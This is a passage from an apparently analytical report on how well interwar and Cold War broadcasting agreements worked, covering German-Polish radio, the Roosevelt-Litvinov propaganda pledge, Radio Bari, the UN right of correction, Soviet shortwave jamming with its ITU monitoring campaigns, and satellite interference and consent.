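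For a while this worked. German stations broadcast a Chopin ceremony from Warsaw in February 1935, and in May they carried live the funeral of Poland's leader, Marshal Piłsudski. German programmes and relays on Polish radio rose from three in 1933 to 32 in 1938. The 1938 total was only 3% of the German programmes that other European broadcasters carried. The Katowice station, in the middle of the disputed region, had declined to join the first relay.

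The agreement also did little about Danzig, a mostly German city under League protection where Poland had special rights. In 1926 the German broadcaster in Königsberg had begun supplying programmes to Danzig's station, under a contract made to look private and commercial so that Poland would find it harder to protest. By the mid-1930s Berlin was choosing the station's managers. Fikus considers the dispute over Danzig one of the most serious obstacles to cooperation.

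Talks in Berlin in February 1936 made little progress, as the German government was putting more pressure on its Polish minority. From 4 July 1939, stations in Breslau and Königsberg broadcast news in Polish every evening, and Breslau added a fiercely anti-Polish programme for Germans living in Poland. Polish Radio broadcast to Germans in German. When Germany invaded in September, army propaganda units took over the frequencies of silenced Polish stations and posed as them, playing the trumpet call from St Mary's Church in Kraków.

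Other governments had used the 1931 text as a model by then. Grandin mentions a regional radio agreement that followed in South America in 1935, but does not give its terms or any case of compliance or breach. The agreement is therefore evidence that the idea spread, but it does not show whether such promises worked.

### The United States and the Soviet Union

On 16 November 1933 the United States recognised the Soviet government, sixteen years after the revolution. The letters exchanged that day, which appear in Roosevelt and Litvinov (1933), in *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov*, include a promise about propaganda that covered far more than radio. Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, made four commitments, of which two mattered most later:

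- The second was to restrain everyone in government service, and every organisation that the government controlled or helped to fund, from acts "overt or covert" that might injure the order or security of the United States. This included propaganda for changing its political or social order by force.
- The fourth was not to permit on Soviet territory any organisation that aimed to overthrow the American political or social order.

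President Roosevelt promised the same in return, but only as the policy of the executive and "within the limits" of its powers under the Constitution and the laws. He could not have promised to silence private Americans who wanted the Soviet government overthrown.

The Soviet Union wanted recognition and hoped for American loans. The United States wanted Moscow to stop supporting American communists, to settle old debts and to let Americans in the Soviet Union practise their religion. Recognition took effect immediately, but on the debts the *Joint Statement by President Roosevelt and the Soviet Commissar for Foreign Affairs* (1933) contains only a hope for a "speedy and satisfactory solution".

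American officials checked compliance by following the communist movement at home, and the American Federation of Labor, a trade union federation, sent them evidence. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt)*, a State Department telegram of August 1934, listed violations of the fourth commitment on evidence that "seems indisputable". The violations concerned the Communist International, or Comintern, the Moscow-based organisation of the world's communist parties. In a later telegram, sent before the Comintern's 1935 congress, the department specified what would break the promise: discussing the American party's policies at Comintern meetings in the Soviet Union, passing resolutions about activities in the United States, or letting American communists take part.

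The congress met in Moscow that summer, and the United States sent a protest note on 25 August. According to the ambassador's telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (Bullitt, 1935), the Soviet official Krestinsky told him that if the note was about the congress, "I can tell you before reading it that it will be rejected." The Soviet government rejected it within two days. The New Zealand Herald's *Russian Reds* (1935) reported that the government maintained it had never assumed any obligations for the Comintern's activities abroad. It also rejected protests from Britain, Italy and Latvia.

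If the Comintern had been independent, that would have been a fair answer to a complaint under the second commitment, which depended on control or funding, but not under the fourth, which covered any organisation Moscow allowed on its territory that had the forbidden aim, whoever ran it. The Soviet government might have argued instead that the Comintern had no particular aim in the United States. In his telegram of 30 August 1935, Bullitt reported "no important reference to the United States" in the published resolutions, though he did find a general programme for world revolution, which presumably included the United States. The omission might have been a small effect of the promise, but it might equally have come from the congress's new tactics, which favoured alliances with other left-wing parties.

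Neither side formally ended the arrangement. Washington publicly disputed the Soviet reading but kept its embassy open, and *Soviet Reply*, a press report from Moscow, mentioned a cut in the embassy's staff as the first consequence. The Comintern's activity was easy to detect because it held its congress openly and the newspaper Pravda printed the resolutions. But the United States lacked a proportionate penalty. It had already granted recognition, and withdrawing that recognition would have been an extreme response to a congress.

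### Britain, Italy and Radio Bari

Radio Bari, in southern Italy, broadcast in Arabic to the Middle East and North Africa, including British-governed Palestine, where Arabs had been in revolt since 1936. According to the Northern Advocate's *Arabs Prefer Italian Broadcasts* (1938), listeners filled cafés to hear it on sets that Britain had given away to promote its own local station. The announcer spoke everyday Arabic rather than the over-educated style of the British broadcasts, and called the rebels heroes and their dead martyrs. Time magazine later described the BBC's Arabic service as a reply to Bari, and noted that its first bulletin reported that the British had executed Arabs.

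Italy may have broken an earlier promise about the station. In *Report Italy Promised to Halt Arabic Propaganda Broadcasts*, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency relayed a newspaper story that Italy had informally agreed to stop the "trouble-making" broadcasts as part of a new accord with Britain. The accord was probably the Mediterranean declaration of January 1937. If so, the promise failed within a year. The cafés were still full in January 1938, and in February a member of Parliament asked whether Bari was still broadcasting against England (Hansard, 1938).

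Britain and Italy made a one-sentence declaration on propaganda on 16 April 1938, printed in *Die Abmachungen von Rom zwischen Großbritannien, Italien und Aegypten* (1938). They agreed that propaganda by either government that was meant to damage the other's interests would be "inconsistent with the good relations" they wanted to establish. The declaration did not mention radio, Arabic or Bari. It did not distinguish between true and false propaganda, and neither government promised to stop anything. Italy could have claimed that a broadcast praising Arab rebels served the Arabs and was not meant to injure Britain.

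The declaration was one of eight documents in a bargain between the two governments. Italy confirmed that it would withdraw its troops from the Spanish civil war and reduce its forces in Libya by at least half, at a rate of a thousand men a week. Britain agreed to help clear the way at the League for states to recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia. Britain also insisted that the whole agreement take effect only after a settlement over Spain, which delayed it until November 1938. Each document was legally "separate and self-contained", so a breach of the propaganda declaration would not by itself have released Britain from the rest.

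It is uncertain whether Bari became milder. In June 1939 a member of Parliament asked if Italy had promised to stop its press attacks on Britain, and the minister, R. A. Butler, answered only by describing the declaration (Hansard, 1939). In April 1940 another member complained of anti-British propaganda from sources controlled by the Italian government, and Butler said he had "no statement to make" (Hansard, 1940). These exchanges suggest that Italian propaganda against Britain continued or returned, but neither concerned Bari's Arabic programmes. Italy declared war on Britain in June 1940.

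### A right to reply

After the war, the United Nations tried a remedy that did not require anyone to stop a broadcast. Its *Convention on the International Right of Correction*, opened for signature in 1953, lets a government answer a news report that it considers false or distorted. The report must be capable of harming the country's foreign relations or its "national prestige or dignity". According to the preamble, the United Nations took this approach because no practicable international procedure existed for verifying news and punishing false reports.

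The grain story from the 1936 convention shows how the procedure works. Suppose a Northland news agency cables newspapers in a third country, Eastland, that Southland has sold 200,000 tonnes of grain, and they print the report. All three countries are parties.

1. Southland writes a communiqué giving its version of the facts, with no comment and no more words than the correction needs. It attaches the original text and evidence that the report came from abroad, then sends everything to Eastland's government and a copy to the agency.
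2. Within five clear days, Eastland must release the communiqué to the correspondents and news agencies working there, through its usual channels for international news. It must do so even if it believes the original report. No newspaper has to print the correction.
3. If Eastland does nothing, Southland can send the communiqué to the UN Secretary-General. Eastland then has five clear days to comment, but only on whether it did its duty.
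4. The Secretary-General must publicise the communiqué within ten clear days of receiving it.

Southland may also refuse the same service to Eastland in future, and either can take an unresolved dispute to the International Court of Justice.

This procedure avoids censorship, since it adds a statement and removes nothing. Nobody has to decide who is right, so a lying government can use it as easily as an honest one. Southland would have to reveal the true figure of 120,000 tonnes, which it wanted to keep secret. If Eastland refused to cooperate, Southland's reply might appear more than two weeks after the dockers had walked out. The convention's largest gap is broadcasting, because it covers only "news dispatches", meaning material that agencies and correspondents send to the media before publication. It would not cover Northland's nightly programme for listeners in Southland or a talk on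 Radio Bari.

The convention on the right of correction had weak support from the start. In 1949 the General Assembly approved an earlier draft by 33 votes to 6, with 13 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Draft Convention on the International Transmission of News*, 1949). That draft also covered how journalists gather and send news, and an American delegate, Erwin Canham, praised it as a charter for that work (Dawn, 1949). When the right of correction came up by itself, the Assembly voted 25 to 22 for it, with 10 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Convention on the International Right of Correction*, 1952). States that mainly wanted better conditions for their correspondents probably had little reason to vote for it.

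The convention needed only six ratifications but did not enter into force until August 1962. It has 17 parties. The last to join were Liberia in 2005 and Montenegro in 2006. No government is known to have used it. Foreign ministries could always issue denials through their embassies and can now publish them worldwide in minutes, so the convention adds little except another government's help in distributing them.

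### What explains the periods of restraint?

Having few parties explains little by itself about whether an agreement worked. It makes it easier to reach an agreement and identify who broke it, but it doesn't give either side a reason to comply. Germany and Poland were the only parties to their arrangements in 1931, 1934 and 1939, yet their broadcasts went from hostile to friendly and back to hostile. The United States and the Soviet Union also had a two-party agreement, and Washington was listing violations within a year.

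Reciprocity explains rather more. Until the Katowice station opened, Poland had few programmes to hold back in exchange for German restraint. Once each side could annoy the other, they reached a deal, but it took more than three years. In 1939 both sides broadcast attacks even though each could still reach the other's listeners. The ability to answer back may have led the broadcasters to negotiate without being enough to make them keep the agreement. In the American case, the United States had little to offer in return, because it sponsored nothing comparable to the Comintern that it could restrain.

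The wider political bargain best fits the timing of cooperation. German and Polish radio were friendliest in 1934 and 1935, when Hitler wanted Poland as a partner, and cooperation ended when he decided to invade. The bargain also helps explain the Soviet case, because Moscow received its main benefit on the first day and had little to lose afterwards. Britain was more careful with Italy and held back the agreement until Spain was settled. But governments that want good relations may tone down their broadcasts anyway, in which case the promise would have no effect of its own.

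Dated scripts or listening records could separate these explanations. If Breslau softened its programmes soon after the Katowice station opened in December 1927, that would point to reciprocity. A change only after January 1934 would point to politics. A lasting change after March 1931, while the two governments were still quarrelling over the border, would suggest that the promise itself mattered, especially if editors' instructions referred to it. To isolate the effect of numbers, a historian would need a government that was on equally good terms with two neighbours but had a bilateral promise with only one.

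The same method would work for Bari. If Italy was restraining the station to secure the larger agreement, its Arabic programmes should have been mildest between April and November 1938 and harsher once the agreement was in effect. If Italy was responding to the BBC, Bari's hostile items should have risen and fallen within days of British ones. British officials did collect this kind of evidence. *File 4/1 (1.a/46) Arabic broadcasts by foreign stations*, from the British Residency in the Persian Gulf, contains a request for weekly summaries of foreign Arabic news about the region. But the request is dated 30 March 1939, almost a year after the signing, so a comparison would need earlier records from elsewhere.

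## What did the dispute over radio jamming show about detection and enforcement?

Jamming is easier to detect than most breaches of a broadcasting agreement, because a jammer works only while it is transmitting. In the 1980s, monitors in at least eight countries located more than a hundred jamming transmitters, most of them in the Soviet Union or allied countries. The ITU had no power to make the Soviet Union switch them off. Soviet leaders ended the jamming in stages in 1987 and 1988, and the timing suggests they did so for political reasons, not because monitors had found the transmitters.

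### How jamming worked

The main targets were Western and Israeli stations that broadcast in the languages of the Soviet Union and its allies. Radio Liberty broadcast to the Soviet Union, and Radio Free Europe mostly to Eastern Europe. The United States funded both, at first secretly through the CIA. Other targets included Voice of America, the BBC, West Germany's Deutsche Welle and Kol Israel.

These stations relied on shortwave signals, which reflect off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and come down hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. The Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, the report of a 2004 conference, gives the example of a broadcast from Spain's Costa Brava that reflected over Wrocław in Poland and came down in Moscow. To block such a broadcast, Soviet engineers had to transmit a strong enough signal on the same frequency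 wherever people were listening.

Governments that jammed foreign broadcasts used local jammers in cities. The ground wave from these jammers travelled along the Earth's surface and was strong near the transmitter but faded quickly. To cover larger areas, governments used distant transmitters whose sky wave reflected off the ionosphere, as the broadcast did. Sowers and Hand (1990), in *Monitoring of Harmful Interference to the HF Broadcasting Service*, describe several jammers near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East. Few Western broadcasts reached that region, so Sowers and Hand assumed that the jammers were aimed at areas thousands of kilometres to the west, which their signals reached after two or three reflections. Sky-wave jamming was less dependable because the jamming signal and the broadcast took different paths through the ionosphere, which changes with the hour and the season.

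In September 1986, two members of the Soviet Politburo, Yegor Ligachev and the KGB's head, Viktor Chebrikov, described the whole jamming system in a secret paper, *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming*. According to the memorandum, 13 long-range centres covered about 30% of Soviet territory. Local centres in 81 cities worked up to 30 kilometres out, and beyond that the quality of jamming dropped sharply. Together the centres reached areas where 100 to 130 million of the country's roughly 280 million people lived, with uneven results. The KGB had known about the gaps for decades. A KGB report of 1959, translated in the Wilson Center's collection *Cold War Broadcasting*, listed the times and frequencies at which Western stations came through clearly in Soviet cities.

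Lehtoranta's *Jamming, or deliberate interference against radio broadcasting stations* draws on a book by Rimantas Pleikys, a former Lithuanian communications minister who interviewed veterans of the jamming stations. Each site usually received its frequency instructions from a control station, and the noise arrived by cable. The operators jammed Radio Liberty with a roar that Lehtoranta's circle called "diesel", and some other stations with a distorted version of Mayak, a Moscow music and news programme. They jammed Radio Free Europe's Polish broadcasts with music until August 1980, then with a babble of many Soviet announcers' voices mixed together.

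Jamming noise spread beyond the Soviet bloc, so countries that had no part in the dispute also lost the use of some frequencies. Lehtoranta cites an April 1988 study in Helsinki, which found that jamming made more than a third of the shortwave broadcasting bands between 6 and 21 megahertz unusable there.

### What it cost

Estimates of Soviet jammers range from about 2,000 to 3,000. The Hoover Institution's report compares some 3,000 jammers with about 150 Western transmitters. Western broadcasters kept adding transmitters and frequencies, and the Soviet Union responded by adding jammers.

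No reliable total exists for the cost of the jamming. The Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere* cites British experts who put it at $1.2 billion a year, more than all Western governments combined spent on the broadcasts. The same newspaper's later report, *Surprise Action Seen as Good-Will Gesture*, mentions an estimate of only hundreds of millions. Ligachev and Chebrikov wrote of "considerable material resources" without giving a sum, but they put the transmitters' total power at about 40,000 kilowatts. Running day and night, the transmitters would put out about 350 million kilowatt-hours a year. At five American cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost less than $20 million, or around $50 million if the transmitters drew three times what they put out. Staff, equipment and construction would have to account for most of any larger figure. Pleikys put the main workforce at 5,000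 or more, which makes $1.2 billion look high.

### Was jamming lawful?

Article 35 of the ITU's convention required members to operate their stations without causing harmful interference to other members' services. The Radio Regulations, the detailed rules attached to the convention, defined harmful interference to include any emission that "seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts" a radio service. Jamming plainly does this. But the definition protected only services that complied with the Regulations, so a government accused of jamming could reply that the other station had no right to the frequency.

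A 1957 dispute shows how this could keep the ITU from acting. According to *Jamming the Stations*, the Soviet Union accused the United States of jamming one of its stations. The United States replied that it had held the frequency since 1953 and that the Soviet station was the one interfering. The Soviet Union claimed to have used the frequency since 1933. The case went to the International Frequency Registration Board, the ITU body that kept the register of frequencies, but the board never resolved it because of the "political factors" involved.

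British officials also doubted at first that the law would help them. According to *British surveillance of postwar Soviet radio jamming* (2024), the Foreign Office's legal adviser concluded in 1952 that "existing conventions did not specifically condemn jamming" and that no suitable court could hear a complaint. The UN General Assembly had condemned jamming by 49 votes to 5 on 14 December 1950, after American complaints to the ITU, but its resolution was only a recommendation. The British position had hardened by June 1984, when the minister Ray Whitney told Parliament that Soviet jamming of the BBC broke both Article 35 and "the spirit and letter of the Helsinki final act" (Hansard (1984)).

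The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 did not ban jamming, although *Jamming Elsewhere* says it did. Western governments and newspapers also often suggested that the Act was stronger on this point than it was. In its passage on broadcasting, the signatories note that radio was spreading more information and express the hope that this would continue. The Act is also a political commitment, not a treaty. It commits its signatories not to intervene in one another's internal affairs, and governments that jammed relied on it too. They argued that jamming was legal against broadcasts that violated the "spirit and letter" of Helsinki, the same phrase that Whitney used against them.

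The Soviet Union defended jamming on the grounds that a sovereign state may protect itself against subversion. This defence had some basis in the case of Radio Liberty. When the station went on the air in March 1953, it was a CIA project, and its declared aims included overthrowing the Soviet regime. The 1936 convention also offered no clear rule against jamming, since Belgium's declaration had left open whatever right to jam already existed. The defence was much weaker for Voice of America and the BBC. Soviet stations had jammed both for years, yet Ligachev and Chebrikov themselves acknowledged that the two broadcasters tried to seem impartial in describing events.

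The Soviet bloc may not have been confident that jamming was legal. At an ITU conference in Nairobi in 1982, Czechoslovakia proposed legalizing it, which would have been unnecessary if the law had clearly allowed it. Western governments jammed broadcasts too. Pleikys counted 31 countries that had jammed at some time, including Britain, which jammed Greek broadcasts during the Cyprus crisis of the late 1950s, when the Foreign Office was trying to keep a right to jam under the 1936 convention. However, Lehtoranta estimates that at one time more than 99% of all jamming came from the Soviet sphere of influence.

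### The monitoring campaigns

The BBC had been logging Soviet jamming since 1948 at Tatsfield, its receiving station south of London, and American intelligence agencies used its findings. But one side had collected this evidence for itself. In February 1984 an ITU conference called for coordinated monitoring around the world, under the Registration Board. Six three-week campaigns followed. The first was in October 1984 and the second in the spring of 1985. Two more took place in 1986, in January and June, then one in July 1988 and a last one that ran from August into September 1989.

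An American government laboratory, the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, coordinated much of the work and analysed the results, with help from Britain, West Germany, Italy, South Korea, Japan, Sweden and Israel. More than 30 monitoring stations took part in the first four campaigns. The Soviet Union could have called this a Western exercise, since most of the cooperating governments were American allies. But anyone with the right receiver could pick up the signals, so it could also have checked the findings or published its own.

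On a set timetable, the monitors spent the first part of each half-hour, usually ten minutes, listening to an assigned frequency on which they expected jamming, and the rest searching a wider band. For each case of interference they recorded the date, time, frequency and strength, and if possible a bearing (the compass direction from which the signal came). Locating a transmitter takes bearings from at least two stations, because each bearing gives only a line on the map and the lines cross near the transmitter.

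Many jammers also sent an identifying marker at intervals, two characters in Morse code such as TU or 7K, presumably so that Soviet controllers could tell which of their own transmitters they were hearing. These markers let the analysts match bearings that monitors in different countries had taken on the same jammer, even when several were transmitting at once. In a separate study in November 1985, monitors heard as many as eleven markers on one programme within half an hour. Investigators of an AI influence operation have no such bearings or markers to work from.

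The laboratory located more than 100 sources this way between 1984 and 1986, but only approximately. Four estimates for TU, a Moscow jammer, all fell within about 160 kilometres of the city. But the first estimate for 7K put it in Belarus, and the next three put it in Central Asia, some 3,000 kilometres away. The laboratory placed a jammer marked B1 in Poland in the first three campaigns and in Czechoslovakia in the fourth. Lehtoranta points out that shortwave signals do not always follow the shortest path, which throws off bearings taken from far away. The method was good enough to show that the Soviet Union was jamming on a huge scale, but a single estimate could place a jammer in the wrong country.

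The table shows how often monitors found jamming in the opening part of the half-hour, when they were listening to assigned frequencies.

| Service | June 1986 | July 1988 | Aug–Sept 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Liberty, Russian | 255 of 256 | 430 of 430 | 10 of 179 |
| Voice of America, Russian | 114 of 114 | Not listed as jammed | 7 of 65 |
| BBC, Russian | 49 of 51 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 23 |
| Deutsche Welle, Russian | 34 of 34 | 41 of 44 | 1 of 22 |
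| Radio Free Europe, Polish | 103 of 105 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 52 |
| Voice of America, Chinese | Not listed as jammed | Not listed as jammed | 68 of 155 |

Sowers and Hand write that jamming of Deutsche Welle's Russian service had greatly diminished by July 1988. Their own figures do not support this, since monitors still found jamming in 41 of 44 periods and logged slightly more individual cases than in 1986. In 1989, about 5% of checks on Radio Liberty's Russian service still recorded jamming. The Soviet campaign had ended months before, so this may have been ordinary interference or jamming aimed at another broadcaster. The Chinese figures show a new campaign that began around the time of the Tiananmen Square killings in June 1989. The monitors located two of its transmitters inside China.

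### When the jamming stopped

Sowers and Hand date the end of Soviet jamming to December 1989 on their first page and to December 1988 two pages later. The 1989 date must be a mistake, since their own monitors found the frequencies almost clear in August 1989. *Surprise Action Seen as Good-Will Gesture* reported that the jamming of Radio Liberty ended on a Tuesday night, which was 29 November 1988. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that monitors first noticed the change that Tuesday, and Lehtoranta gives the same date. The Hoover Institution's report gives 21 November, in an account of how George Woodard, who worked for the stations in Munich, heard the news. The newspapers reported the change within days, so 29 November is the safer date.

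That night was the largest of several steps:

- On 20 January 1987 the Soviet Union stopped jamming the BBC's Russian service.
- On 23 May 1987 it stopped jamming most of Voice of America's services.
- On 1 January 1988 jamming of Polish-language broadcasts largely ended.
- On 29 November 1988 the Soviet Union stopped jamming Radio Liberty, Deutsche Welle and Kol Israel.
- On 21 December 1988 jamming of Radio Free Europe's Bulgarian service ended.
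- In March 1989 jamming of broadcasts in Dari and Pashto, the main languages of Afghanistan, ended.

### How many people listened anyway

Jamming reduced audiences but did not come close to eliminating them. The best-known estimates come from Gene Parta and other researchers at Radio Liberty, who could not run surveys inside the Soviet Union and instead interviewed more than 50,000 Soviet citizens travelling abroad between 1972 and 1990. Because the government chose who could travel, these people were not typical, so the researchers used a computer simulation developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to project their answers onto the whole adult population.

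By one estimate, Western radio reached about 25 million Soviet listeners on an average day and more than 50 million in an average week from 1978 to 1990. Voice of America reached nearly 15% of adults a week for most of that time, and the BBC and Radio Liberty reached 5 to 10% each. Listening was most common in Moscow, Leningrad, the Baltic republics and the Caucasus. Moscow, Leningrad and the Baltic republics had clusters of jammers, so listeners there must have found ways around the noise.

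After the jamming of Radio Liberty stopped, its weekly audience rose to 15 or 16% of adults, nearly 35 million people. If jamming explains the whole difference, it had been keeping away a third to two-thirds of the station's potential listeners. It probably doesn't, because interest in politics was growing quickly in 1988 and 1989, and Soviet émigrés thought the station had recently become less strident, which may also have attracted listeners.

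In the 1970s, sociologists at the Soviet Academy of Sciences studied six cities and also concluded that foreign radio had a large audience, with more than half the urban population listening fairly regularly. Their result is not directly comparable with Parta's, because it left out the countryside and included people who tuned in mainly for music. Official figures could be false. In the 1980s, Poland's state polling centre lowered its earlier estimates of Radio Free Europe's audience, apparently to please the Communist Party.

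### Why did it stop?

Detection explains little about when the jamming ended. The Soviet Union jammed Western stations for forty years while the BBC and others recorded it. Sowers, Hand and Rush published the results of the first two ITU monitoring campaigns in December 1985, in *Monitoring of Harmful Interference to the HF Broadcasting Service*, but monitors still found Radio Liberty's Russian service jammed in 255 of 256 periods in June 1986 and in all 430 periods in July 1988. By then, every Soviet jammer that the monitors could identify had a new Morse identification marker, although the jamming centres had not moved. Woodard believed that Soviet operators changed their markers often once they discovered that the West was logging them. If so, exposure led them to make the jammers harder to identify.

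The legal rules do not explain the timing of Soviet jamming either, because they stayed much the same while it started and stopped. The Soviet Union did little jamming of Voice of America and the BBC between June 1963 and the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. It mostly stopped again in 1973, two years before the Helsinki Final Act, and resumed jamming in 1980 despite that agreement. *Jamming and the Law of International Communications* links these changes to East–West tension and even more closely to particular crises inside and outside the Soviet Union.

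Western governments could not enforce the Helsinki Final Act in court, but it may still have given them bargaining power. The Soviet Union wanted to host a human rights conference in Moscow in 1991 as part of the process the Act had begun. Western governments could refuse to attend, and jamming was one of their objections. When Czechoslovakia announced in December 1988 that it would stop jamming Radio Free Europe, Western diplomats connected the decision with Moscow's hopes for the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

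Saving money was probably a reason for the last step in ending Soviet jamming, but not for the earlier ones. In September 1986 Ligachev and Chebrikov recommended that the Soviet Union stop jamming Voice of America and the BBC. They wanted to use the freed transmitters, rather than save money, to improve the jamming of four stations they considered openly anti-Soviet, among them Radio Liberty and Deutsche Welle. In January 1987 the Soviet Union switched the transmitters that had jammed the BBC to jamming Deutsche Welle and Radio Liberty. In November 1988 it shut the whole system down, so saving money could have been a motive then. Ben Wattenberg, vice chairman of the American board that oversaw Radio Liberty, suggested that Moscow no longer thought jamming worth its cost, since audio and video cassettes were bringing in foreign information anyway.

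Hungary's communist government had reached that conclusion earlier, without any reform like Gorbachev's. In 1963 a report to the Politburo found that the country's jamming was ineffective, and the party leader, János Kádár, decided to end it in January 1964. Officials also assumed they might get milder Western broadcasts in return.

Soviet officials may have hoped for a similar exchange in 1986. Gayner's *Escaping the Soviet Radio Trap*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research group, opposed a Soviet proposal on broadcasting. Gayner urged the United States to offer nothing in return for an end to jamming and to stop asking American commercial stations to carry Soviet programmes. The proposal was under public discussion by November, and by then Ligachev and Chebrikov had already recommended, for their own reasons, that the Soviet Union stop jamming Voice of America.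 Moscow may therefore have been seeking concessions for something it was already inclined to do.

The change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev fits the timing best. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Yuri Gremitskikh, attributed the end of jamming against Voice of America in 1987 to glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, and called it "an act of good will" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to Continue Jamming 2 Stations*). That explanation is incomplete, because the 1986 memorandum describes the same step as a way to jam other stations better. It is more convincing for November 1988, when the Soviet Union stopped jamming stations that its leaders had still regarded as hostile two years earlier. American officials took that decision as a gesture ahead of Gorbachev's meeting with President Reagan and President-elect Bush, which was due a week later. The Soviet government gave no reason at the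 time. A Politburo paper from autumn 1988, like the one from 1986, could show how much weight the leaders gave to openness, the summit, the human rights conference and the money.

### Interference with satellites

Governments now jam satellites as well as shortwave. A television company sends its programme up to a satellite, which repeats whatever reaches it on that frequency. Anyone who sends up a stronger signal can therefore disrupt the channel for every viewer the satellite serves. Lehtoranta reports claims that a Turkish ground station did this to Med-TV, a Kurdish channel, in 1997 and 1998.

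Since 2024, European governments have taken complaints about Russian interference to the Radio Regulations Board, the ITU body that replaced the Registration Board. France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden have reported interference with satellites, according to Space Intel Report, a trade publication. The Baltic states and Finland have complained about interference with satellite navigation, whose signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a transmitter across the border can drown them out. The ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* places the source of that interference on Russian territory.

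The Board can examine the evidence, remind a state of its obligations, ask the two sides to meet and publicise the case. It cannot fine a state or close a transmitter. In response to interference with navigation, it told governments to cooperate urgently and "again urged" them to prevent such interference. The ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record that in March 2026 the Board had before it another complaint from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and a report on a meeting between Lithuania and Russia. In *On Starlink in Iran & Russia jamming of European satellites* (2025), the space journalist Peter de Selding treated the satellite dispute as a sign of the ITU's weakness.

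Russia, like the Soviet Union, has offered a justification for interference. According to Space Intel Report, it told international regulators in July 2025 that civil and commercial satellites supporting Ukraine's armed forces were legitimate targets. This argument concerns war rather than propaganda, and a board of radio specialists is poorly placed to judge it. Russia also uses the same procedure as its accusers. In March 2026 it complained to the Board about interference with its own satellites. The Board deferred the complaint to its next meeting because it had arrived late and did not relate to anything on the agenda.

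Shortwave disputes continue too. Britain complained to the same meeting about interference with its shortwave broadcasts, and China responded with results from its own frequency monitoring. When both sides present measurements, the Board has to decide whose to believe before it can ask anyone to stop.

The Board also struggles to stop interference between countries whose governments are not hostile to one another. Italian FM stations have been interfering with broadcasts in neighbouring countries, and the ITU wrote to Italy's foreign ministry asking it to act. Most of the affected neighbours still reported a lack of progress in March 2026. Italy reported taking steps to satisfy the European Commission and avoid an infringement procedure, which can end in court and a fine. The Commission cannot threaten Russia with this procedure because Russia is outside the European Union.

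## Why did states not agree on consent for satellite television?

Most governments wanted the right to refuse television that another country sent by satellite directly into homes. The states best able to send it would promise only to give notice and hold talks. UN delegates argued over prior consent for ten years. In 1982 a majority in the General Assembly gave up on Western agreement and adopted a non-binding resolution. By then the ITU had restricted foreign satellite television through a technical plan that applied regardless of programme content.

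### Why direct broadcasts alarmed governments

Early communications satellites sent signals so weak that only a large ground station could pick them up. A state broadcaster or telephone authority usually ran the station and chose which programmes to pass on to local transmitters. In the 1960s engineers expected to build satellites powerful enough for a household to receive with its own small dish. Foreign programmes would then reach homes without a local relay that the government could switch off.

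The government would also have little chance of jamming the programme. Television satellites usually orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where they match the Earth's rotation and appear fixed in the sky. A household dish points at that one spot and picks up little from elsewhere. A jammer on the ground would reach only nearby homes, because the signals travel in straight lines and are blocked by hills and buildings. Jamming the satellite itself would also cut off viewers in the country that sent the programme.

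Some governments wanted to ban direct satellite television before the technology was ready. *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (Malanczuk, 1984), a German lawyer's history of the dispute, describes a 1966 proposal by the United Arab Republic (now Egypt). The proposal would have used the Outer Space Treaty, then under negotiation, to forbid direct satellite television until states had agreed on special rules for it. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, France, Brazil, India and Mexico supported the idea, but the United States and Britain blocked it. In 1968 Canada and Sweden persuaded the UN's space committee to set up a working group on the subject.

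### What the governments wanted

In August 1972 the Soviet Union sent the UN a complete draft treaty. Article V allowed a state to broadcast to another by satellite only with the receiving state's express consent. Other articles prohibited certain kinds of programme and made each state responsible for all broadcasts from its territory, including those by private companies. Under Article IX, the receiving state could use any means it had against an unlawful broadcast, even in outer space. Malanczuk points out that this would have justified jamming from orbit or destroying the satellite. Soviet diplomats later indicated that they meant only lawful measures.

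A consent requirement alone would have let a government keep out any programme it disliked, so the Soviet Union hardly needed its proposed rules on content as well. Malanczuk suspects that it included them to have something to give up in negotiations. In 1977 it offered to drop them if other states accepted consent, but Western governments refused.

On 9 November 1972 the General Assembly told the space committee to draw up principles, and stressed the importance of an international agreement. The vote was 102 to 1, with 7 abstentions, and the United States voted against. Six days later UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, went further and adopted a declaration that called for prior agreement between the sending and receiving states. That vote was 55 to 7, with 22 abstentions.

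Most developing countries also wanted to require consent, partly for different reasons from Moscow's. They feared hostile propaganda, but also programmes not intended as propaganda. Delegates' stock examples were a Spanish bullfight shown in India and a documentary on the European women's movement shown in Saudi Arabia. Many of these states were young and still trying to build a national identity. Their governments worried that advertisements and scenes of Western comfort would make people expect things the economy could not provide. They also wanted satellites for their own use, especially to teach people who could not read, which India had already tried with American help. Malanczuk takes these concerns seriously but adds that many of the governments also depended on controlling what their people could learn.

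Ecuador argued that requiring consent served freedom of information. Its delegate said that this freedom implies "the existence of choice, of participation and of consultation", and that a viewer who can only turn off the set has no real choice. The argument has some force where a rich foreign broadcaster might drive out the only local channel. But a consent requirement would give the choice to the government, and viewers have more choice when they can turn off a foreign programme than when their government has refused it.

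Both free and unfree states favoured some form of consent. Canada and Sweden sought a compromise that kept it. Canada was a democracy with a free press, but it feared that American companies would dominate its television. Sweden was generally sympathetic to developing countries. France also favoured consent.

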